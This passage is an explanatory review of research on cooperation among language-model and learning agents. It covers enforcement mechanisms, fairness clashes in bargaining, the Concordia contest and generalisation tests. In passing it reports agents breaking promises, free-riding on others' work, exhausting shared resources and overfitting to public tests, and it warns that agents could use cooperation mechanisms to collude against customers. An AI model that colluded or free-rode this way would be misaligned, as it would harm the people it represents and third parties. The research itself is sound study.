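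In these games, every payoff is stated and the cooperative outcome is obvious. They don't cover disputes about which cooperative outcome is fair, or situations that agents learn about only through open-ended conversation.

### When successful models spread

Users may abandon models that do badly, so Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a changing population. All six models began with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

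Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, because models that sometimes cooperated lost out to those that never did. With a mechanism, selection raised the average, to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1.00 under mediation and contracts. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, where each agent's results depend on a group of changing partners.

The first set of results can be misleading about a single model. In one simulation of the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. Its early success had depended on a mix of opponents that later changed.

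These simulations are encouraging for designers who expect agents to improve, but they change only how common each model is and don't include models learning to exploit the mechanism. Real users also choose models for many reasons besides their performance in social dilemmas, so weak cooperators could remain common.

### Why more information can reduce cooperation

Reputation did badly from the first round, when the models other than Gemini defected 50–100% of the time in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Later partners saw records full of defections and defected in response. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record.

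The average payoff was lower with Reputation+ than with Reputation−, although the extra histories in Reputation+ should have helped, since the stronger theorem depends on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma under Reputation−, the average payoff fell from 1.54 points to 1.41 and then 1.32 as *δ* rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9, even though a higher chance of further rounds should also favour cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents the benchmark as the start of a research programme on when and why such mechanisms work.

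Repetition can also become less effective at sustaining cooperation when agents see many past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play the same four kinds of game for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In a long record, a defection stays visible for many rounds, and each retaliation adds another defection. When the researchers replaced the record with an equally long invented history of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so length alone was not the cause.

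They then retrained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, which suggests that training on one dilemma can help in others. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the model played only against copies of itself. An agent that had only learned to cooperate with everyone would have done just as well in this test, but a defector could exploit such an agent.

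### Where contracts did worst

Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and an agent's only reason to defect is that others might. Each agent gets 5 points if all cooperate. The mechanisms ranked in almost the reverse of their order in the four main games.

| Mechanism | Average payoff in Stag Hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
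| Reputation− | 4.96 |
| Reputation+ | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged only 3.53 with contracts. Qwen had averaged 3.56 without any mechanism, so contracts did not help it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. An agent has to propose, vote on and sign a schedule of payments, and it can go wrong at each step. In Stag Hunt, an agent needs only some assurance that the others will cooperate, which a record of past cooperation provides more directly.

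The wording of a contract can also matter. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested six models on a board of red and blue squares. Each move onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent scores only if it reaches the goal, so agents may need to use their chips for each other's moves. They can promise to do so, but without a contract they failed to keep 32% of their promises on average.

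The researchers compared two ways of recording a contract about who pays for which squares. One turned it into a structured list that software enforced, giving a score of zero to any agent that couldn't pay. The other kept the original conversation, and a separate language model decided at each turn whether the contract covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both agents reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the structured list and 46% with the conversation.

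The agreements themselves covered about the same number of squares. Most covered slightly too few, so the agents had to make further deals during the game. Agents relying on the conversation proposed about half as many deals, usually because they thought their contract was sufficient.

When one agent could reach the goal alone, the structured contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's score. A stronger agent that understood this might decline to sign. Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself, so the results may not hold for mixed groups. They also ran most models only once per board.

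### An earlier method: learning which rewards to give

All these mechanisms leave the solution to the agents. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) instead adds an outside planner that gives the players rewards and penalties and learns which ones produce the highest total payoff. Each player is a simple learning program with one adjustable number, *θᵢ*, that sets its probability of cooperating.

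The planner cannot raise the players' total payoff directly, because its own rewards do not count towards that total. It can only influence what the players learn. It therefore looks one learning step ahead and adjusts its own settings, *θₚ*, by

Δ*θₚ* = *ηₚ* Σ *ηᵢ* · (∂²*Rᵢ*/∂*θₚ*∂*θᵢ*) · (∂*V*/∂*θᵢ*).

Here *V* is the players' total payoff without the planner's rewards, *Rᵢ* is the reward that player *i* expects from the planner, and the *η*s set the speed of learning. The first derivative measures how far a change in the planner's settings would push player *i* towards cooperating. The second measures how much the players would gain in total if player *i* cooperated more. The planner strengthens rewards for which their product is large.

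The same rule worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, an agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but if the other defects, it does better to cooperate. Baumann's 2022 thesis gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds without the planner, after 4,000 rounds with it, and after another 4,000 with it switched off.

| Game | No planner | With planner | Planner switched off |
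|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt because no player could gain by defecting against a cooperator. In the other two games, doing so became profitable again as soon as the rewards stopped. A designer who tested only with the planner running would have seen almost identical results in all three games.

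Keeping the planner on need not require large rewards or punishments. It learned to reward cooperation while cooperation was rare and to punish defection once defection was rare, so the total it had to hand out fell towards zero. But this planner had direct access to the players' internal settings. When it instead had to estimate the effects of its rewards from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken. In a more complex game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins, training was unstable and never produced consistent cooperation.

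### What each mechanism needs

The experiments supplied records, mediators and payments automatically. Outside a simulation, someone has to provide them.

| Mechanism | What must be in place |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, recognise each other and do not know when they will stop |
| Reputation | Accurate shared records, and identities that agents cannot discard |
| Mediation | A mediator that does exactly what it announced |
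| Contracts | A way to check what each agent did and to transfer payoffs between them |
| Learned rewards | An outside body that can pay agents and predict how they will learn |

Contracts had the best average score in the four main games, but they need some of the strongest enforcement. Two shopping agents that meet once, with no court or payment service behind them, cannot use a contract. Some payoffs also cannot be transferred, such as the sentimental value an object has for the person an agent represents. Repetition scored lower, but two agents that deal with each other every day can use it without a third party.

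A mechanism that works well can still harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, "cooperation" means that two sellers keep their prices high, at their customers' expense.

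## Disagreement about fairness: a limit on general bargaining methods

In the four main CoopEval games, the cooperative outcome is obvious and agents need only a reason to choose it. In many negotiations, however, several outcomes would benefit everyone, and the agents disagree about which is fair. A contract can enforce any of these deals, but only once the agents agree on one. If each agent holds out for the deal it considers fair, they may all end up with nothing.

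Several general rules exist for picking a fair deal. Any of them would let the agents agree on a deal if they all used it, but agents from different developers may use different rules.

### Three deals and three rules

Suppose agents A and B can choose one of three deals, and both get nothing if they disagree.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | Sum | Product | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
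| 6, 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| 4.5, 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

The *sum rule* picks the 10–1 deal because it has the highest total. The *product rule*, or Nash bargaining solution, picks the 6–4 deal because it has the highest product of the two agents' gains over having no deal. The *worst-off rule* picks the equal deal because it is best for whichever agent gets less.

All three deals are Pareto-optimal, since switching from one to another always leaves one agent with less. The rules are also general because they need only the payoffs, so they work the same way for office chairs and for airspace. But if A follows the sum rule and B follows the worst-off rule, A holds out for 10–1, B holds out for the equal deal, and both get nothing.

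The sum rule produces the largest total gain, and the worst-off rule protects the weaker agent, but both assume that a point is worth the same to A as to B. If B's payoffs are measured in units a tenth of the size, the deals become (10, 10), (6, 40) and (4.5, 45). The sum rule then picks the last deal and the worst-off rule picks the first, the reverse of their original choices. The product rule still picks the middle one. As *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) recounts, John Nash proved in 1950 that only the product rule satisfies all of a short list of desirable conditions.

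However, the product rule can also give odd results. If the 10–1 deal improved to 25–1, its product would rise to 25 and the rule would switch to it. B's payoff would fall from 4 to 1, although no deal had become worse for anyone.

### Which games allow the disagreement

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train agents separately and then let them interact. They call a clash between the agents' standards of fairness *normative disagreement* and sort games by whether it can occur. In their examples, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they go to different ones.

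| Type of game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination, neither player cares which concert they attend. In the symmetric problem, the players prefer different concerts, but a coin toss gives each an average payoff of 2.5, and every impartial rule selects it.

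In the asymmetric problem, the sum rule selects Bach and the worst-off rule selects Stravinsky. The product rule selects a coin toss, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Tossing a coin is no longer neutral, because it favours one of the competing standards.

Fairness rules can still exclude some demands. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial rule would pick (1, 11).

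### What happened when standards differed

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two games with one clear form of cooperation, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and in two asymmetric bargaining games. The bargaining games were the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly, and a new version of the Coin Game. In this version, two players move around a grid and can collect some coins only together and others only alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take a coin alone.

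In one training method, LOLA, each agent accounts for how the other agent will learn. The second method is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns a cooperative strategy that does best by a given standard, and a punishment strategy that it switches to when its opponent stops cooperating. For that standard, the researchers used either the sum rule or an inequality-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

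In the two games with one clear form of cooperation, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, independently trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. The table gives the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the new Coin Game, where 0 means cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible outcome by either standard.

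| One player accepts | Other accepts sum rule only | Other accepts inequality-averse rule only | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse rule only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players held different standards, the score was either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which standard. This is probably because a serious clash occurs only when each player holds a standard that favours its own side. In the three-deal example, if A wanted the equal deal and B wanted 10–1, each would ask for less than the other was willing to give. Developers may well prefer standards that favour their own side, so the harmful combination could be the more common one.

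The tit-for-tat agents also made matters worse when an opponent acted on a different but impartial standard of fairness, because they sometimes mistook its moves for defection and punished it.

### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive policy*, a strategy that can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version works as follows:

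1. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable standards, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. If the opponent's moves don't fit that standard, the agent checks whether they fit a different one.
3. If they do, the agent picks again from its own set, at random or with a preference for some standards.
4. If the opponent is simply defecting, the agent punishes it.

Agents that check for a different standard before punishing avoid the mistake that the simpler agents made. In the worst case in the table, making one player accept both standards raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the other player do so raised it to 0.91. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no standard in common.

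The agents had help that real ones may lack. They knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of standards by hand.

### Flexible agents are easier to exploit

An agent that accepts both standards will follow the inequality-averse rule if its opponent accepts nothing else. This matters to a developer, as the three deals show. Suppose a strict agent accepts only its preferred deal (10–1 for A, the equal deal for B), while a flexible agent accepts any of the three, and two flexible agents settle on 6–4.

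| | B is strict | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 0, 0 | 10, 1 |
| **A is flexible** | 4.5, 4.5 | 6, 4 |

This is a game of Chicken between the developers, since each does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. A's developer does better with a strict agent if the chance that B is flexible is above 53%. For B's developer, the threshold is 67%. If both developers overestimate the chance that the other's agent is flexible, and so deploy strict agents, they get nothing.

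Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on what agents with different standards can achieve. Suppose one pair of strategies in Nash equilibrium produces the 10–1 deal, and another produces the equal deal. If A plays its 10–1 strategy while B plays its equal-deal strategy, A can get at most 4.5 and B at most 1. If A got more than 4.5, it would gain by using its 10–1 strategy whenever B aimed for the equal deal, so the equal-deal strategies would not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning limits B to 1. An agent designed to exceed these limits against many kinds of opponent can no longer be part of an equilibrium, which leaves it open to exploitation.

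Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two advanced AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may be locked in before they discover that their demands are incompatible.

### Bargaining about how to bargain

Agents could instead negotiate over the fairness rule itself, which economists call *meta-bargaining*. Each agent names a rule, and a fixed mechanism turns their rules into a deal. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, builds on a 1986 mechanism by Eric van Damme to justify the product rule. The result holds for any number of agents and allows them to name any bargaining rule. But the agents must first agree on the mechanism, and its design matters because a flawed one can lead to inefficient deals. Naeve-Steinweg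 (1999) showed that van Damme's version could produce outcomes that were not Pareto-optimal, and proposed a modified one.

Even agents with the same standard of fairness can clash if they estimate the payoffs differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Collaborative game specification* proposes that they first agree on a shared model of the situation. In its toy example, two agents play Chicken with slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Both follow the sum rule, but they disagree about which outcome has the higher total, and a quarter of the time neither gives way. Under the proposal, they report their estimates, average them and apply the sum rule to the averages.

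Each agent could gain by distorting its report, so the other has to reject any report that differs too much from its own estimate. Honest agents will therefore sometimes fail to agree on a model. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges that agents who share a model can still make incompatible commitments.

A *safe Pareto improvement* makes disagreement less harmful without changing the agents' standards of fairness. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default demand and a fallback. If the default demands clash and both fallbacks specify the same better outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults.

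DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, they don't meet, but both might accept the third slot as a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the earlier three-deal example, that minimum is 4.5 for A and 1 for B.

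This is much better than nothing, but the agents can still fail to agree on anything above that minimum. They may also insist on different fallbacks, which recreates the original problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which makes it exploitable.

### What language models do

Language models often avoid a breakdown by giving way. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers, while programs designed to maximise their own gains often rejected them. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Pairs of models told to be fair always agreed, and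 pairs told to be greedy still agreed 93.7% of the time. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), however, cooperation fell sharply when models with selfish personalities played Battle of the Sexes, another name for the concert game.

Splitting everything equally is another way to avoid an argument, but it can be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents shared resources for projects with different needs. They requested equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents could have asked what each project required, but an equal split let them avoid discussing it.

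*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included the Nash demand game. In that game, each player demands a share of a pot, and both get nothing if the demands exceed the total. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two models that each demanded 32% would leave 36% of the pot unclaimed, and two that each demanded 51% would get nothing. A model's willingness to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded. But this problem is easier than the three deals, because an equal split is the obvious way to divide a single pot.

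A model given a standard won't necessarily follow it. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated over intensive-care beds and other hospital resources. One agent had texts on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, but did not consistently choose what that theory recommended. Its opponent had either no assigned theory or a demographic bias. None of these experiments paired models with competing standards of fairness in an asymmetric game, so they don't show how often such models would fail to agree.

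### Fixing a standard for one industry

An industry can prevent the clash by requiring all its agents to use the same rule. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), for example, adopts the product rule as its benchmark for agents that divide gains in areas such as supply contracts and wireless spectrum. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers are better placed to coordinate than the systems they build, and could make their systems compatible or jointly develop a single system. The standard has to be specific. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions writing strong norms of impartiality into a model's published specification, but such norms would not determine which rule to use, because the sum, product and worst-off rules are all impartial.

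A fixed standard moves the disagreement to the people who choose it, and how hard their choice is depends on the industry. For example, if the payoffs are in money and the agents can pay each other, A can accept the 10–1 deal and give B 4.5. Each then has 5.5, which is the best possible result by all three rules. The agents might still argue about what each would have earned without a deal, but much of the original conflict is gone.

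If payments are impossible, it matters whether firms change roles. A firm that is in A's position half the time and in B's half the time would average 5.5 under the sum rule, 5 under the product rule and 4.5 under the worst-off rule, so every firm has a reason to choose the sum rule. But if some firms are always in A's position and others always in B's, as shippers and carriers might be, they face the same dispute as their agents, though they have more time to settle it and need to do so only once.

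The standard also covers only the agents that adopt it. If freight companies choose the sum rule and hospitals choose the worst-off rule, a freight agent and a hospital agent negotiating over a delivery may still fail to agree.

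## Cooperating in unfamiliar situations: the Concordia contest

A freight agent dealing with a hospital agent may face both unfamiliar rules and an unfamiliar counterpart, and an agent can cope with one but not the other. For example, Renting and colleagues' graph network coped better with new scenarios than with tougher opponents. A test of general cooperative skill therefore has to vary both the situation and the other agents.

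### Holding out rules and partners

Researchers treat a test scenario as a combination of the rules of the situation and the other agents in it. They can then test an agent with rules, partners or both that it did not meet in training. An agent that does badly with new partners under familiar rules has probably learned habits that suit only its old partners, while doing badly under new rules with familiar partners probably means it memorised the old situation.

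Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents played in small grid worlds with background players they had not met in training. The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest, named after the simulator it ran on, extended the approach to language-model agents, which describe in words what they want to do.

### How the contest worked

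*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. A program called the Game Master read what each agent was trying to do, decided what happened and told the agents what they could observe. The contest used five kinds of situation.

| Situation | What the agents do |
|---|---|
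| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds |
| Labour action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side |

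In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and a few were background players. These tested whether the copies would keep cooperating with each other when the background players might not cooperate. In other scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority. These tested whether the agent could recognise how the other players already cooperated and join in.

An invented version of the strike shows why both are necessary. Five workers each earn 1 coin for a day's work and nothing for a day on strike. If at least four of them strike today, the boss pays 3 coins tomorrow, when everyone works. Otherwise, tomorrow's pay stays at 1 coin. Each worker gets 3 coins over the two days if all five strike and 2 coins if nobody does, but a worker who stays at work while the other four strike gets 4. The table gives the coins each copy of an agent earns under three rules.

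| Agent's rule | Four copies, one worker who never strikes | One copy, four workers who never strike | One copy, three workers who always strike, one who never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Never strike | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strike only if that would tip the balance | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A test with only the first population would not distinguish the agent that always strikes from the more careful one. The careful agent has to find out what the others intend, and in the contest it could also try to change their minds.

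Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by paying for a stronger one. Teams wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and set the model's prompts. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents from 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios.

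These scenarios had new background players, places, times and group sizes, but they came from the same five kinds of situation. An agent prepared for one labour dispute, for example, met another labour dispute. The contest therefore tested how well agents generalised to new counterparts more severely than how well they generalised to new kinds of conflict.

### What the agents achieved

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. The agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario, but below 0.5 in most. The maximum may have been impossible to reach in some cases, since the organisers deliberately included a few populations that would not cooperate.

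A comparison with a simple baseline, which the organisers called the "rational agent", is easier to interpret. Only five of the submitted agents clearly beat the baseline. Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse, so much of the teams' extra code either made no difference or hurt performance on the held-out scenarios.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The effects of the eight skills are hard to separate, because there were only 14 scenarios and most kinds of situation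 had several labels.

One entry, MegaMind, was a portfolio agent that chose among several "expert" personalities based on what had happened so far. Its designers had noticed that no single strategy suited every interaction. MegaMind ranked first on the held-out scenarios by Elo rating, a score calculated from pairwise comparisons. When the five highest-rated agents and the baseline then played each other, its rating was the lowest of the six, though three other ranking methods, which treat each result as a vote, placed it fourth. The winner of this final round had ranked fourth in the earlier one. Its designer built it to look for common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

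MegaMind's fall is weak evidence against portfolios, because its lead had been small. It was 24 Elo points ahead of the eventual winner, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. But its selector had done best among background players written by the organisers, and that advantage did not carry over to play with the other strong entries.

Two teams tried to use the structure of the test. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it seemed to be among allies. Both finished below the baseline by Elo rating.

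Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the results, as teams made 878 submission attempts and so had many chances to fit their code to the public scenarios. There may be other causes, since the held-out scenarios included uncooperative populations and some participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest. Without the held-out scenarios, the organisers would have had only the higher scores.

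The choice of model limits what the results show about present systems. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text, and agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another. A stronger model might avoid these mistakes with the same code, so the average of 0.426 reflects the weaknesses of a small 2024 model as well as those of the teams' strategies. Nobody appears to have rerun the contest with newer models.

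### Newer models in games with hidden rules

The closest test of recent models is in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, played two games adapted from Melting Pot with some of the rules hidden.

In OpenCleanup, five agents earn points by collecting apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning earns no points and requires the right tools, which an agent has to discover by picking up two in order and trying them on the waste. Four basic tools make 16 ordered pairs, seven of which have an effect, so there are about 58 million possible sets of rules (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10). In OpenHarvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a group that eats them all destroys the orchard. The agents play five trials under the same hidden rules and take notes between trials.

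In OpenCleanup, the agents discovered nearly all their recipes in the first two trials, but in nearly every model's team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept both cleaning and earnings high, while teams of GPT-6 Sol cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In OpenHarvest, every team eventually ate its last apple. Claude's teams kept the orchard alive much longer than the others, but became less patient after the second trial.

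These agents were learning about each other as well as the rules, and some of what they learned made free-riding more attractive. A designer can't assume that an agent able to understand an unfamiliar situation will also cooperate in it.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models together, which resembles the minority position in the Concordia contest. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning the river for everybody while two of the others almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude couldn't preserve the apples alone, and it gave up leaving them to regrow because the other four models ate them. The researchers used only three sets of hidden rules per game, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

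A cooperative minority sometimes changes how the other agents in a group behave. *You Only Align Once* (2026) reports that adding one Qwen agent trained to cooperate raised cooperation among unmodified Llama agents from 65% to 92%.

High cooperation can also come from a fixed habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. If the pool fell short, the players lost all the units they had kept with probability *p*. If the group succeeds, a player that contributes its fair share of 20 keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 20 whenever *p* is below ½. The group should therefore contribute nothing at low risk and exactly 120 at high risk.

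Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 each at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing wasted the money. Someone who tested them only at high risk, in groups of identical copies, could have mistaken this habit of contributing for skill.

The problem appeared when the agents had new partners. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall. With scripted partners, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play was to contribute the fair share, which they usually did anyway.

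### Training in many kitchens

Varied training might prevent such narrow habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver.

Agents that train together in one kitchen often settle on an arbitrary convention, such as always walking clockwise. A new partner who walks the other way gets stuck. The usual remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners. Jha and colleagues instead kept one partner, a copy of the agent itself, and varied the kitchen. If *S*(*a*, *b*, *m*) is the score when agent *a* works with agent *b* in kitchen *m*, the two approaches look for the agent *a* that maximises

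- the average of *S*(*a*, *b*, *m*) over many partners *b* in one kitchen *m*, or
- the average of *S*(*a*, *a*, *m*) over many kitchens *m*.

Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, even those trained with varied partners. They had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left, that were useless when the stove was somewhere else. Agents trained across different kitchens could cook in the new ones, including with partners from separate training runs. They also coordinated with new partners better than the single-kitchen agents did in the five standard kitchens, where only the single-kitchen agents had trained.

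Specialisation still had advantages. An extra 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen improved an agent's scores with new partners there, but made it worse in unfamiliar kitchens. In games with 80 human participants, agents trained for the specific kitchen with a method called E3T scored highest. But the participants preferred working with the agents trained across kitchens, which adapted more and bumped into them less often.

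Training on varied layouts does not always remove the need to train with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents must meet on one of two goals. Agents trained only on varied layouts handled new layouts well with a familiar partner, but with a new partner on a new layout, they scored about half as much as agents trained on both varied layouts and varied partners.

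The combined method first trains several agents across many layouts, then trains a new agent to work with them, including less skilled versions saved early in training. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In Overcooked, it scored higher with 73 human participants than all five methods it was compared with, three of which train agents with varied partners in the kitchen where they will be used. The five did not include E3T, the strongest specialist from the earlier study, so it is still unclear whether the generalist now beats it.

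These results are good evidence of transfer between layouts and partners, but only within one game whose rules never change. The two cooks also share a reward, so their interests don't clash. When interests do clash, more training can make agents less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models opportunistic, although they were initially inclined to cooperate. A method that accounts for how the other agent learns did better in three two-player dilemmas, and greedy agents could not easily exploit the agents it trained. Neither study shows whether practice across many social dilemmas would teach an agent to cooperate in a new one.

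### Do simple games predict teamwork?

Full simulations are slow and expensive. Simple games like those in CoopEval could replace them if models' behaviour in the games predicted how well they work together on real tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested this with 41 openly available models.

Each model first played six games against copies of itself. Copies of the same model then formed four teams that analysed a dataset in sequence and wrote a scientific report, drawing on a shared budget for the text they processed. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness on scales from 0 to 1.

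The table shows the change in each grade associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a behaviour. The estimates control for the other games, model size and scores on three standard benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking more from the pool in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Making more effort when the lowest effort determines the reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
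| Contributing more to avert a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contributing more to a group fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking more from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Only the O-Ring game points the same way for all three grades. In this game, two groups of five players draw on one pool of 200 units. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units to improve its own work, and both groups have to reach a production of 50 for anyone to be rewarded. If all ten players take *w* units each, a group produces

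1000 × (200 − 10*w*)/200 × (*w*/10)⁵.

Production is 23 if each player takes 5 units, which is too little, and 54 if each takes 6, which is enough. Each player receives a reward of 20 units, so each ends up with 14 after taking 6 but only 10 after taking 10. Playing well means spending just enough to do the work properly. The science task requires much the same skill, since a group that exhausts its budget leaves the report unfinished. The result is therefore stronger evidence of transfer between two similarly structured problems than of a general cooperative disposition.

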